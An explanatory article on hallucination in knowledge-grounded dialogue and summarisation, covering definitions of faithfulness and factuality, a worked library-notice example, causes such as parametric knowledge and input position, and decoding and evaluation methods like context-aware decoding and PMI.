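# Hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue and summarisation: how models ignore supplied knowledge and how to measure it

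## Writing from supplied knowledge and the ways it fails

A language model learns a good deal about the world by being trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This is its parametric knowledge. Many uses instead require the model to work from text it is given, such as answering questions from a company's manual or summarising a patient's record in half a page. The supplied text is the source, the model's output is the response, and a claim is any statement in the response that a reader could check on its own. Researchers usually call it hallucination when a response contains claims that the source does not support. The term does not cover other failures, such as leaving out what the user needed or burying it in chatter.

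### The two tasks

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the model receives the conversation so far and a source, then writes the next turn. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) describe this set-up in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, using notation that others have since adopted. The history H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁) is the sequence of earlier turns, and the source K = (k₁, …, kⱼ) is a collection of statements or passages. The response r must cohere with H, and some non-empty part of K must support it. People in conversation often make remarks instead of asking questions, so more kinds of reply are acceptable than in plain question answering.

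*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines summarisation as shortening a document while keeping what it tells the reader. Here K is the document and r is the summary. A general-purpose summary can be treated as having no H. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) does this in its test items, which have a source, a history and a response for dialogue but only a document and a summary for summarisation. When someone asks a specific question, such as why revenue fell in the third quarter, H holds that request. It then matters as much as it does in dialogue, because a summary that serves one request may be useless for another.

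A small example makes the notation concrete. A public library posts a notice, which an assistant receives as K:

- k₁: The library is closed from 3 March for repairs.
- k₂: It reopens on 14 April.
- k₃: Loans due in between are extended to 30 April.
- k₄: The returns box is at the side door.
- k₅: The children's room is shut until June.

A user writes, "My book is due on 20 March. What should I do?" That message is H. Consider three possible responses:

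- Reply A: "You can renew it online, or pay the late fee when you return it."
- Reply B: "The library will be closed then."
- Reply C: "Great question! Libraries are wonderful places. Your loan is extended to 30 April, and you can use the returns box at the side door, which is emptied daily."

None of them is absurd, and a reader who had not seen the notice might well prefer A to B.

### Faithfulness and factuality

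Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the claims in a response. Factuality is the degree to which those claims are true of the world, regardless of the source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the source dates Google's founding to 2001 and the response gives 1998. The response is true but unfaithful, whereas an answer of 2001 would have been faithful but false. Similarly, if the library's staff do empty the returns box every day, Reply C is right about the box but still unfaithful, because the notice doesn't mention it. If the repairs overrun by a week, a reply that gives 14 April as the reopening date is faithful to the notice but false.

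*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of corrected dialogues, defines the first notion precisely. A response r is faithful to K if and only if K has a non-empty subset M such that M ⊨ r, which means that r must be true whenever every member of M is true. Under this definition, a single unsupported claim makes the whole response unfaithful, whereas a graded measure counts how many claims are supported.

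Read strictly, the definition also rejects the most useful sentence in the three library replies, "Your loan is extended to 30 April". The notice extends only loans that fall due during the closure, so the sentence follows only when the notice is combined with the user's remark about 20 March. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by counting the dialogue history as a source alongside the supplied text. The sensible policy is probably to take facts about the user's own situation from H and everything else from K.

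K and the world sometimes disagree. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation would mark this as an error, but a researcher in open-domain question answering would not. The paper proposes that every evaluation state its "conflict policy", the rule for which source takes precedence. In the library case the notice takes precedence, since the user wants to know what this library has decided.

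Additions that happen to be true are harder to judge, and researchers disagree about them. Maynez and colleagues found that one system had correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they are factual and improve the summary. But when annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles by the systems of 2020, over 90 per cent of the added material was false. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. In one dataset, the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, and the human summaries scored below the models' average when the checker looked only at the source. Their scores recovered once the checker could consult outside knowledge, so the source-only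 check had been penalising people for following their instructions. Whether a true addition is a fault therefore depends on what the writer was told to do, and an evaluator has to settle that before labelling starts.

Ji and colleagues point out that some papers measure factuality against the source itself, so what they call "factuality" is what others call faithfulness. Readers of a published score should therefore check what the graders compared the response with.

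### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Researchers on summarisation sorted unsupported claims into two kinds long before chat assistants existed. Ji and colleagues gave the definitions that are now standard: an intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. In one of their news examples, the article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 but the summary gives 2021, which is an intrinsic error. In another, the summary of an article about a COVID-19 vaccine says that China has started clinical trials, which is an extrinsic error because the article doesn't mention China.

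The distinction between the two terms is less clear than it looks. Maynez and colleagues, writing two years earlier, classified errors by where the material came from. An error was intrinsic if the model had built it from material in the document, and extrinsic if the model had brought it in from elsewhere. One of their summaries called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentioned both Khan and the office, so they classed the error as intrinsic. Yet by their own account the article simply did not confirm that Khan had held the post, so the error would be extrinsic under the later definition.

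*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) changed the definitions again. It calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or isn't supported by it. "Emptied daily" is therefore extrinsic under the 2022 survey and, on the most natural reading, intrinsic under the 2025 benchmark, although Ziwei Ji worked on both. The newer definitions avoid counting outdated knowledge as hallucination. A model whose training stopped in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, which has been false since the Paris games but matches everything the model learned, so Bang and colleagues don't think it should be called a hallucination. For work with a supplied source, the new definitions help little and carry a considerable risk of confusion, so "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are safer terms.

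Even those two can be hard to tell apart. In a pilot for BEGIN, a benchmark of dialogue responses, Dziri and colleagues had annotators try to separate contradictions, unsupported but relevant statements, and off-topic remarks. The boundaries were difficult to define and annotate, so the researchers merged all three into one class, "not attributable", which applies whether or not the statement is true.

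### Five failures

Contradictions and unsupported additions are claims that should not be in the response. Three other failures involve how the model uses the source and responds to the user's need.

Ignored knowledge is the failure to use a source that is relevant to the request. Even people do this. In one of the conversations behind FaithDial, a human speaker with a passage on where surfable waves occur wrote instead about "a little hidden cove near me". Models that ignore a source usually rely on parametric knowledge, because of their training and how they process long prompts. This failure is easy to confuse with making an unsupported claim, but a model may recite from memory something that the source also contains. Its claims then pass a faithfulness check even though it never used the source. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't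 show whether the model extracted it from the source or recited it from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that once the passage is in the prompt, extracted and recited claims look alike even in the model's internal signals.

The habit is clearer when the source lacks the needed fact. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same questions with and without the decisive information in the source. Most tended to over-answer, meaning they answered even when that information was missing. Some of those answers were correct, which suggests the models drew on memory.

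Omission means leaving out a key fact, one from the source that a good response to the request should contain. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, in which a user asks for a summary of the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. The one-sentence response says that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but has "some challenges too". The report supports all of this, but the user learns little from it. Cheng and colleagues call such responses ineligible and count them as wrong.

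Filler is text that answers nothing the user asked, such as pleasantries, generalities and digressions. BEGIN puts replies like "Hello there!" in a separate "generic" class so that a metric does not penalise ordinary small talk as heavily as a misleading statement. The same class includes "I don't know about that". Admitting ignorance is the right response when the source lacks the answer, and FaithDial instructed its annotators to do so. But it is over-abstention when the source contains the answer, as the library notice does.

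The three replies divide as follows.

| Failure | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored knowledge | yes | no | no |
| Contradiction | arguable | no | no |
| Unsupported addition | yes: online renewal, late fee | no | yes: "emptied daily" |
| Omission | yes: the extension | yes: the extension | arguable: the closure |
| Filler | no | no | yes: the first two sentences |

Reply A reads like general knowledge about libraries, and nothing in it comes from the notice. Annotators could disagree about whether it also contradicts the notice. The late fee looks like an addition because the notice does not mention fees, but a strict annotator would call it a contradiction, because a book on loan until 30 April is not late when the library opens on 14 April. Reply C does not mention that the library is closed on 20 March. This is an omission only if the closure is one of the key facts,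 and someone has to list those before anyone can judge the reply. The children's room surely does not belong on that list.

### Why one score cannot hold them

None of the five failures implies another. Suppose a good reply says that the library is closed on 20 March, your loan now runs to 30 April, and there is a returns box at the side door. Adding "It reopens on 1 April" would introduce only a contradiction, while adding "Staff empty the box daily" would introduce only an unsupported addition. Removing the clause about the loan would create an omission, and starting with "Great question!" would add filler. Ignored knowledge depends on how the model produced the reply, so no edit to the text can introduce it. A model that had memorised an identical notice could write the good reply without using K. In practice, though, the failures tend to occur together. A model is unlikely to have memorised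 a local library's notice, so if it ignores the one supplied, it will almost certainly omit the loan extension.

Measurements on real summaries also show that faithfulness can vary separately from completeness and conciseness. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a three-sentence summary that scores 33 per cent for faithfulness because only one sentence is free of factual error, 75 for completeness because it conveys three of four key facts, and 66 for conciseness because two of its sentences bear on those facts. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) reports that when a summariser was instructed to favour conciseness over completeness, its completeness score fell from 3.43 to 2.40 while its faithfulness stayed at 0.94, so an evaluator who tracked only faithfulness would have missed the change.

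Such an evaluator can also be gamed. Maynez and colleagues observed that the first sentence of any document follows from the document, so a system that copies it out gets full marks for support. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports a milder version, in which very short summaries score well on faithfulness but are unhelpful, and it therefore averages faithfulness with completeness. The average penalises very short summaries, but it gives a summary with 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.4 for completeness the same score as one with those figures reversed, which is full of unsupported claims.

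Requiring a response to pass every test at once has a similar drawback, because models with nearly equal combined scores can fail in different ways. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues accept a response only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Gemini 3 Pro reached 46.1 per cent on this combined measure and GPT-5 reached 44.1, a gap well inside the margin of error. The two models differed more on the separate tests. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4 per cent of its responses, against 59.9 for GPT-5, but avoided contradictions in only 57.3 per cent, against 64.7 for GPT-5. That difference would matter to someone choosing a model for medical leaflets.

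## Why models ignore knowledge they are given

Shuster and colleagues argued in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) that giving a model relevant text reduces false statements. In their approach, a search step finds passages and the model writes its reply with those passages in its prompt. Retrieval fills gaps in what a model knows, but it cannot help much when the model ignores a passage already in its prompt. Researchers have traced this behaviour to the examples models learn from, their reliance on parametric knowledge, the position of the needed text in a long input, and the demand that a reply be lively as well as accurate.

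### Training data

In 2022, developers typically built a dialogue model by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained language model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example paired a conversation and a passage with a reply that a person had written. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that reply, whatever it contains, so if the person disregarded the passage, the model learns that a good reply can do so.

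In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) measured how often human-written replies contained unsupported information in three widely used datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Crowdworkers had written the replies while chatting about a topic with a snippet of text in front of them. Two linguists compared 200 random replies from each dataset with the snippets. Using a version of the BEGIN labels, they classified replies as fully supported, hallucinated, partly hallucinated, generic, or "uncooperative", which means supported by the snippet but unsuited to the conversation. On Wizard of Wikipedia, their agreement was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

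The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the same linguists labelled 200 replies from each. GPT-2 is a general language model. DoHA processes the passage and the conversation separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with control codes that steer it towards objective, supported statements. The figures below are the percentages of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
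|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

In each dataset, more than half of the hallucinated human replies were what the linguists called disclosure: opinions, feelings and personal experience. A person can truthfully say "I love to surf", but a model that learns to say it is making it up. The first row therefore measures how badly the datasets suited their purpose, and is a poor guide to how often the crowdworkers got facts wrong. The high figures are probably not an artefact of a small sample, since four trained crowdworkers who labelled 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies put the share of hallucinated replies even higher, at 74.4 per cent.

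Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models amplified the hallucination in their training data in every case except CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. The table supports this for GPT-2, which exceeded the human rate by 15 to 19 points. For CTRL on the other two datasets, the differences are 0.5 and 1.3 points, which chance could easily produce with 200 replies on each side. CTRL avoided amplification on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42.0 per cent of its replies there were uncooperative, compared with 8.5 per cent of the human replies, mostly because it copied large pieces of the snippet whether or not they answered the other speaker.

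An audit can show that bad data and bad behaviour occur together, but showing that the data causes the behaviour requires changing the data and training again, as the FaithDial project did. Dziri and colleagues had workers review a large sample of Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and rewrite 84.7 per cent of the informed speaker's replies, removing whatever the snippet did not support and paraphrasing what it did. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4 per cent were faithful.

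The researchers fine-tuned T5 separately on the original and rewritten conversations, and three people judged each of 200 replies. Training on the rewritten conversations reduced the share of hallucinated replies from 55.8 per cent to 23.2 per cent. The improvement carried over to material the model had never trained on. On TopicalChat, T5 hallucinated in 41.0 per cent of replies after training on FaithDial and in 71.4 per cent after training on TopicalChat itself. Since the architecture was the same throughout, the training data must account for most of the difference. But the data do not explain all hallucination, since the model still hallucinated in nearly a quarter of its replies after training on almost clean examples.

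FaithDial also produced a hallucination critic, a classifier trained on about 14,000 hallucinated replies and 20,000 faithful ones. Measured with the critic, retraining cut T5's hallucination rate from 46.5 per cent to 4.3, a far better result than the human judges gave. One likely reason is that the hallucinated examples all came from the original dataset, while many of the faithful ones came from the FaithDial editors. A classifier can tell many of these examples apart by recognising the editors' style, and a model fine-tuned on FaithDial writes in that style.

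Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *CHARP*, that FaithDial teaches models to paraphrase the snippet and ignore the conversation. They fine-tuned a dialogue model called GODEL on FaithDial, then deleted the conversation at test time, leaving only the snippet. The critic's hallucination rate fell from 0.3 per cent to zero even though the model could no longer see the user's question, so this metric doesn't measure whether the model answered it. Word overlap with the human reply fell only from 15.5 to 13.1.

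They then built a test set, also called CHARP, by editing 1,080 FaithDial examples so that each snippet contained one relevant fact and one distracting one. In one example, the user says her sister is a baker in France and later asks which other country might suit the sister. The snippet mentions bakeries in both France and Germany, and only the earlier turn rules out France. Each example also has an easy version, which repeats the needed detail in the final question. Human judges accepted 21 per cent of GODEL's replies on the easy version and 13 per cent on the hard version, which leaves the detail in the earlier turn. The critic flagged 0.6 per cent of GODEL's replies to the hard version as hallucinated, but 16 per cent of the correct answers that people had written.

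These results do not quite show that the models ignore earlier turns, because the models also failed most of the easy version, which requires no earlier turn. Ghaddar and colleagues designed the easy version as a control, and wrote that poor performance on it would suggest a mismatch between CHARP and the training task. FaithDial's snippets contained no planted distractor, so models trained on it had little practice in choosing between facts. Better evidence comes from comparing Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on FaithDial with the same model given only three worked examples in its prompt.

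| Human verdict, per cent of replies (easy / hard version) | Fine-tuned on FaithDial | Three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 / 27 | 26 / 13 |
| Answers the user but adds unsupported material | 0 / 0 | 34 / 37 |
| Repeats the whole snippet | 32 / 35 | 12 / 9 |
| Repeats only the irrelevant fact | 20 / 19 | 0 / 0 |
| Severe hallucination or other error | 1 / 1 | 21 / 32 |

Fine-tuning on FaithDial produced more replies that were fully correct, but fewer that answered the user. The first two rows add up to the share that did, which fell from 60 to 36 per cent on the easy version and from 50 to 27 per cent on the hard one. The training had replaced unsupported additions with indiscriminate copying, the same trade-off as with CTRL. Larger models of the period did better without such training. With three examples, Mixtral got 71 per cent of the easy version and 64 per cent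 of the hard one right.

### Parametric knowledge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The source, the user's request and what the model learned in training all affect every logit, which doesn't record how much each contributed. For example, a model trained on many library websites will give "online" a high score after "You can renew it". If the source is a notice that doesn't mention renewal, it may do little to lower that score.

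Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, describe an example in which a supplied document conflicts with what the model learned in training. They gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was true when most of its training text was written.

Their remedy, context-aware decoding or CAD, runs the model twice at every step, once with the source in the prompt and once without. The second run estimates what the model would say from memory alone. CAD then scores each candidate token as

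(1 + a) × logit with the source − a × logit without the source

where a is a number the user sets. Setting a to zero gives ordinary decoding. A larger a favours the tokens that gained most from the source. In terms of probabilities, CAD takes each token's probability with the source, multiplies it by (probability with the source ÷ probability without it) raised to the power a, and rescales the results to sum to one.

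The following logits for the Argentina question are invented, with a set to 1 and only two candidate words.

| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the source | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Logit without the source | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| CAD score | 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Ordinary probability | 62% | 38% |
| Probability under CAD | 18% | 82% |

The document raised the score for "Three" by two points and left the score for "Two" unchanged. "Two" still scored higher, as it had without the document, so ordinary decoding would probably give the outdated answer. CAD adds the two-point rise a second time, which puts "Three" ahead.

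CAD had a large effect on some 2023 models. The NQ-Swap test replaces the answer in a passage with another name and checks whether the model gives the replacement. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6 per cent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 per cent with CAD. FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions and had already been exposed to the underlying questions, started at 73.0 per cent and gained only 4.1 points. CAD amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the source, so it can only work if the source has already changed those predictions. Its success therefore means that in many of these failures the source had influenced the model's predictions, but parametric knowledge had outweighed it.

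CAD can make a model get a question wrong when it already knows the right answer, because the run without the source gives that answer a high logit, which CAD subtracts. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives a real case. A passage lists "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", and the question asks who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*. Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly with ordinary decoding, but under CAD it answers "Zooey Rice". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Jones scores 5.0 with the passage and 4.0 without, while Rice scores 3.5 and 0. With a set to 1, Jones ends on 6.0 and Rice on 7.0, because CAD subtracts 4.0 from Jones's score and nothing from Rice's.

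Lee and colleagues tested CAD on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradict what the models had learned, but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. An adaptive variant, AdaCAD, reduces the correction where the two runs agree. It avoided the loss on ordinary passages, but raised scores on contradictory ones by only 3.2 points. Another variant, CoCoA, also accounts for the model's confidence.

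Lee and colleagues trace part of the problem to CAD's second run, which removes the passage and therefore also removes or rewrites the instruction to use it. CAD thus amplifies two influences at once. To separate them, Lee and colleagues swapped in another question's passage in one run and reversed the instruction ("ignore the passage") in another. The passage affected the models' word choices about 22 times as much as the instruction did. The instruction, however, mattered mainly when passage and memory disagreed, which makes it the safer influence to amplify. Their method amplifies the two separately, with the instruction's strength set at twice the passage's. It gained 7.2 points on passages that contradicted the model's memory and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but generation took about three times as long as usual. Telling the model to follow the passage even against its own knowledge is simpler,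 and gained 3.4 points on NQ-Swap by itself.

All these methods assume that the passage should override the model's memory. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, studied the reverse error by taking questions that a model answered correctly from memory and adding a passage with a plausible distraction. When asked when the United States normalised relations with China, one model correctly answered 1 January 1979, but it switched to 1978 when given a passage that mentioned an announcement that year. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini also lost correct answers. Tao and Agrawal's method falls back on the run without the passage when the runs with and without it agree and the model is confident. This is sensible for general question answering, but an assistant told to rely on the source would then be answering from memory, so its reply could be correct but unfaithful to the source.

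Models also add parametric knowledge when it doesn't conflict with the supplied text. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 single-fact sentences from a Wikipedia article with the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic. They split each response into single facts and used an entailment model to check which ones followed from the input. When 30 or more sentences were supplied, about two thirds of the facts did. The rest came from elsewhere, such as GPT-4o's remark that the Boeing 717 seats up to 117 passengers. The request did not forbid outside knowledge, but developers should expect such additions if they assume that supplying a text will confine the model to it.

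Studies of models' internals have begun to show where supplied and memorised knowledge compete. Most language models consist of layers containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and feed-forward blocks, which transform the information at each position and hold much of what the model has memorised. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes two ways a model can end up following its memory instead of the source: attention heads fail to retain information from the source, or feed-forward blocks overwrite it with memorised facts. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division in models that process images, where attention favoured what the picture showed and feed-forward blocks favoured prior knowledge. A small group of attention heads in the upper layers determined which prevailed.

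Intervention experiments partly support this account. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often a model follows the context. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which heads that promote the context can switch to promoting memory when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effects of several interventions do not simply add up. These results make it doubtful that each model has a fixed set of "source heads" that a developer could strengthen.

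*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single source at least 94 per cent of the time when nothing in the prompt cued the competing fact from memory. Results on NQ-Swap were much weaker. The six models tested by Lee and colleagues averaged 56.9 with ordinary decoding, against 76.0 for the same questions with the original passages. The test itself may explain part of the gap. NQ-Swap inserts names mechanically, so a passage may credit the role of Captain Phasma in *Star Wars* to Paige O'Hara, and a model may treat such a passage as a mistake. When researchers wrote fluent false passages instead, models followed them in 96 per cent of cases. Most current models probably follow a clear, plausible source over memory, and the remaining failures occur mainly when the source is odd or incomplete, or doesn't contain the answer.

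### Position in the input

The sources discussed so far have been short, but a summariser may receive a hundred documents and have to find the relevant text before using it. Earlier work on question answering had found that models often miss information in the middle of a long input. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) asked whether summaries are also less faithful to the middle of the input.

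Wan and colleagues generated summaries with six models, among them GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, mostly from sets of five news stories or from scientific articles in five sections. For the largest dataset, SummHay, which has 100 documents and about 88,000 words per input, they used existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had to distinguish summaries that were unfaithful to a document from those that said little about it. If a summary had one accurate sentence about each of five documents, comparing the whole summary with any one document would give a score of 20 per cent. They instead used an entailment model, MiniCheck, to compare every sentence with every document, and assigned each sentence to the document that supported it best. They then averaged the scores by document position.

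On four of the six datasets, most models showed a U-shaped pattern, with sentences about the first and last documents more faithful than those about the middle ones. The exceptions were SummHay, where the three models behaved differently, and a dataset whose instructions ask for a synthesis across documents. But position may not explain the pattern, because the middle sections of a scientific article may be harder to summarise than the introduction and conclusion. A second experiment gives better evidence because it varied the order of the documents. The researchers put the most important ones first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarise each version. The table gives its faithfulness scores.

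| Dataset | Most important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific articles) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news stories) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (related scientific papers) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Placing the important documents in the middle gives the lowest score on only two of the five datasets, and marginally the highest on the scientific and medical articles. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-4o was most sensitive to middle placement, but their measure counts improvements and declines equally. Averaged across the rows, the score is 80.9 with the important documents first and 80.6 with them in the middle. The largest effect is on SummHay, where putting them last scores nearly 22 points higher than putting them first.

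That fits another of their experiments, in which they added documents one at a time. On the long scientific and medical articles, faithfulness fell at first and then recovered, perhaps because the models began to rely mainly on the end of the input. Tao and colleagues had found a different pattern in 2024. With 25 or more sentences of context, GPT-4o drew mainly on the first quarter and used the second half less than the middle. Position mattered in both studies, but which part of the input is underused seems to depend on the model, the length and the task.

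Attempts to fix this mostly did not work well. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the first or last documents helped at those positions, but telling it to focus on the middle ones helped on only some datasets. Summarising each document separately and merging the results did worse than a single plain prompt on every dataset, and so did updating a running summary one document at a time. The running summary tended to stay faithful to the first or last document and lose what came between.

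### Lively replies and faithful ones

The crowdworkers who disregarded their snippets were trying to hold a conversation, as they had been asked to, and a good conversation needs things that an encyclopaedia sentence doesn't contain, such as a reaction, an opinion or a question. A model given the same task may sound wooden if it copies the source, but drift from the text if it responds more freely.

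Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, studied this trade-off through decoding, the rule that selects each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks at random among the more probable tokens, which makes the language more varied but gives more chances to pick a false word. With Llama2-7B on FaithDial conversations, a judge model rated 86.9 per cent of greedy replies faithful, but only 75.3 per cent of replies from top-k sampling, a common form of random choice. The score for varied wording was 31.4 with greedy decoding and 36.2 with top-k sampling. CAD produced more faithful replies than greedy decoding (90.4 per cent), but they were also more repetitive and closer to the source's wording.

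The researchers' alternative, Collaborative Decoding or CoDe, also runs the model with and without the source. It scores each token as

α × logit with the source + (1 − α) × logit without the source

This is the CAD formula with α in place of 1 + a. CoDe keeps α between zero and one, so it adds the second run, whereas CAD subtracts it because its weight on the first run is above one. The idea is that a model without an encyclopaedia passage in its prompt talks more naturally, and some of that phrasing is worth keeping. CoDe recalculates α for every token. α rises when the two runs disagree, which may signal a conflict with the source, and when the run with the source is more confident. A second step re-ranks the best candidates, favouring tokens that resemble words in the source or attend strongly to them.

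CoDe scored 90.8 per cent for faithfulness and 35.6 for varied wording, making it about as faithful as CAD and nearly as varied as sampling. Human judges also preferred its replies to those from greedy decoding for naturalness, by 1.5 to one. When the re-ranking step was removed, faithfulness fell to 85.5 per cent, below plain greedy decoding. Blending in the freer run therefore still trades some faithfulness for variety, and re-ranking makes up the loss.

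The loss of faithfulness from switching from greedy decoding to sampling was already shrinking in somewhat newer models. When Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on five other models, Qwen-2.5-3B lost 5.1 points, the 7B version lost 2.5 and the 14B version lost 0.3. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.7 points, though it is about the same size as the Llama2 model that had lost 11.6. A capable model gives unsupported words so little probability that sampling from its likelier choices rarely picks one.

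### Which causes still matter

Parametric knowledge is the explanation with the strongest evidence for current models. Work published as late as November 2026 shows that intervening on it changes what models write. It would also explain the over-answering that Zhang and colleagues found in most models. Direct conflict between parametric knowledge and the supplied text, which CAD was built to handle, is probably now the smaller part of the problem, at least where one clear passage answers the question.

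Training data come second among the four causes. The FaithDial retraining is the cleanest experiment on any of them, but it used T5, which developers have long since replaced. Fine-tuning still makes a model more likely to produce replies like those it was trained on, so training data surely affect current models too. The size of the effect, 33 points in T5, may differ because today's assistants learn from very different material.

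The evidence on position is weaker, because it comes from models of 2024 and earlier and the reordering test only partly supports the idea that models use the middle of the input least. The SummHay result is still large enough to justify shuffling the documents when summarising very long inputs, to see whether the summary changes.

The pull towards lively replies is the weakest explanation, at least in the form that decoding experiments can detect, since the loss was only 0.3 points. A developer's instruction to be warm and chatty is a different kind of pressure, and a good score under random sampling doesn't show how well a model will handle it.

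## Testing whether a model uses the source

A correct answer may come from memory, so an evaluator cannot tell from the responses alone whether the model used its source. Changing the source can reveal this. If the model took a date from the library's notice, it should give a different date when the one in the notice is changed, and say the date is missing when it is removed. A model that relies on memory will give the same date each time.

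### Three tests on the library notice

If a model's training data included a copy of the notice, the model could write "30 April" without using K. To test whether it does use K, an evaluator can remove the fact, replace it, or leave the notice unchanged and compare probabilities.

In the removal test, the evaluator first asks about the book due on 20 March with the full notice in the prompt, and tells the model to answer only from the notice and to say so if the answer isn't there. This run shows whether the model can answer when it has the fact. The evaluator then deletes k₃, the line that extends loans to 30 April, checks that no remaining line reveals the new due date, and asks again. A good reply would now say that the notice doesn't explain what happens to loans, though it could still mention the closure and the returns box. If the model still writes "30 April", the date came from memory.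 If it writes "You can renew it online", it has used general knowledge about libraries.

To replace the fact, the evaluator changes "30 April" to "7 May" wherever it occurs and asks the same question. A model that answers 7 May used the notice, while one that answers 30 April relied on memory. The evaluator can also use an invented value, such as a notice that extends loans "to the Feast of Orlun". No model could have learned this in training, so a model that mentions the feast must have taken it from the source. An invented value is enough to test whether the model reads the source. A false value that contradicts something the model learned is a harder test, because it also shows whether the model follows the source or its memory when they conflict.

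The probability test needs no edit. The evaluator takes a finished response r and has a language model compute how probable that response is with the source in the prompt and without it. The difference between the logarithms is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log P(r | K, H) − log P(r | H)

A positive value means that the source made the response more probable. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

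| Response | P with the notice | P without it | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your loan is extended to 30 April." | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 6.7 |
| "You can renew it online." | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.7 |
| "Great question!" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| "Your loan is extended to 30 April.", scored by a model that has memorised the notice | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

The notice makes the sentence about the loan 800 times as probable, makes the one about online renewal less probable, and has no effect on the pleasantry. Context-aware decoding makes the same comparison while the model is writing. In the last row, the sentence is word for word the same and the notice fully supports it, yet its PMI is close to zero because the model would have written it anyway. That result is reasonable as a test of whether the source made a difference, but misleading as a test of whether the response is faithful.

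### What PMI detects in dialogue

*Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposed PMI as a measure of faithfulness specifically for dialogue, where many replies make sense only in light of the previous turn. In one of the paper's examples, a document says that creating a Social Security account is free and the user asks whether it is. "Yes, of course" is a faithful reply, but it shares no content words with the document, so a metric based on word overlap will score it poorly. PMI can score it as faithful because both terms of the formula include the conversation history, H, and the document makes a "yes" more likely.

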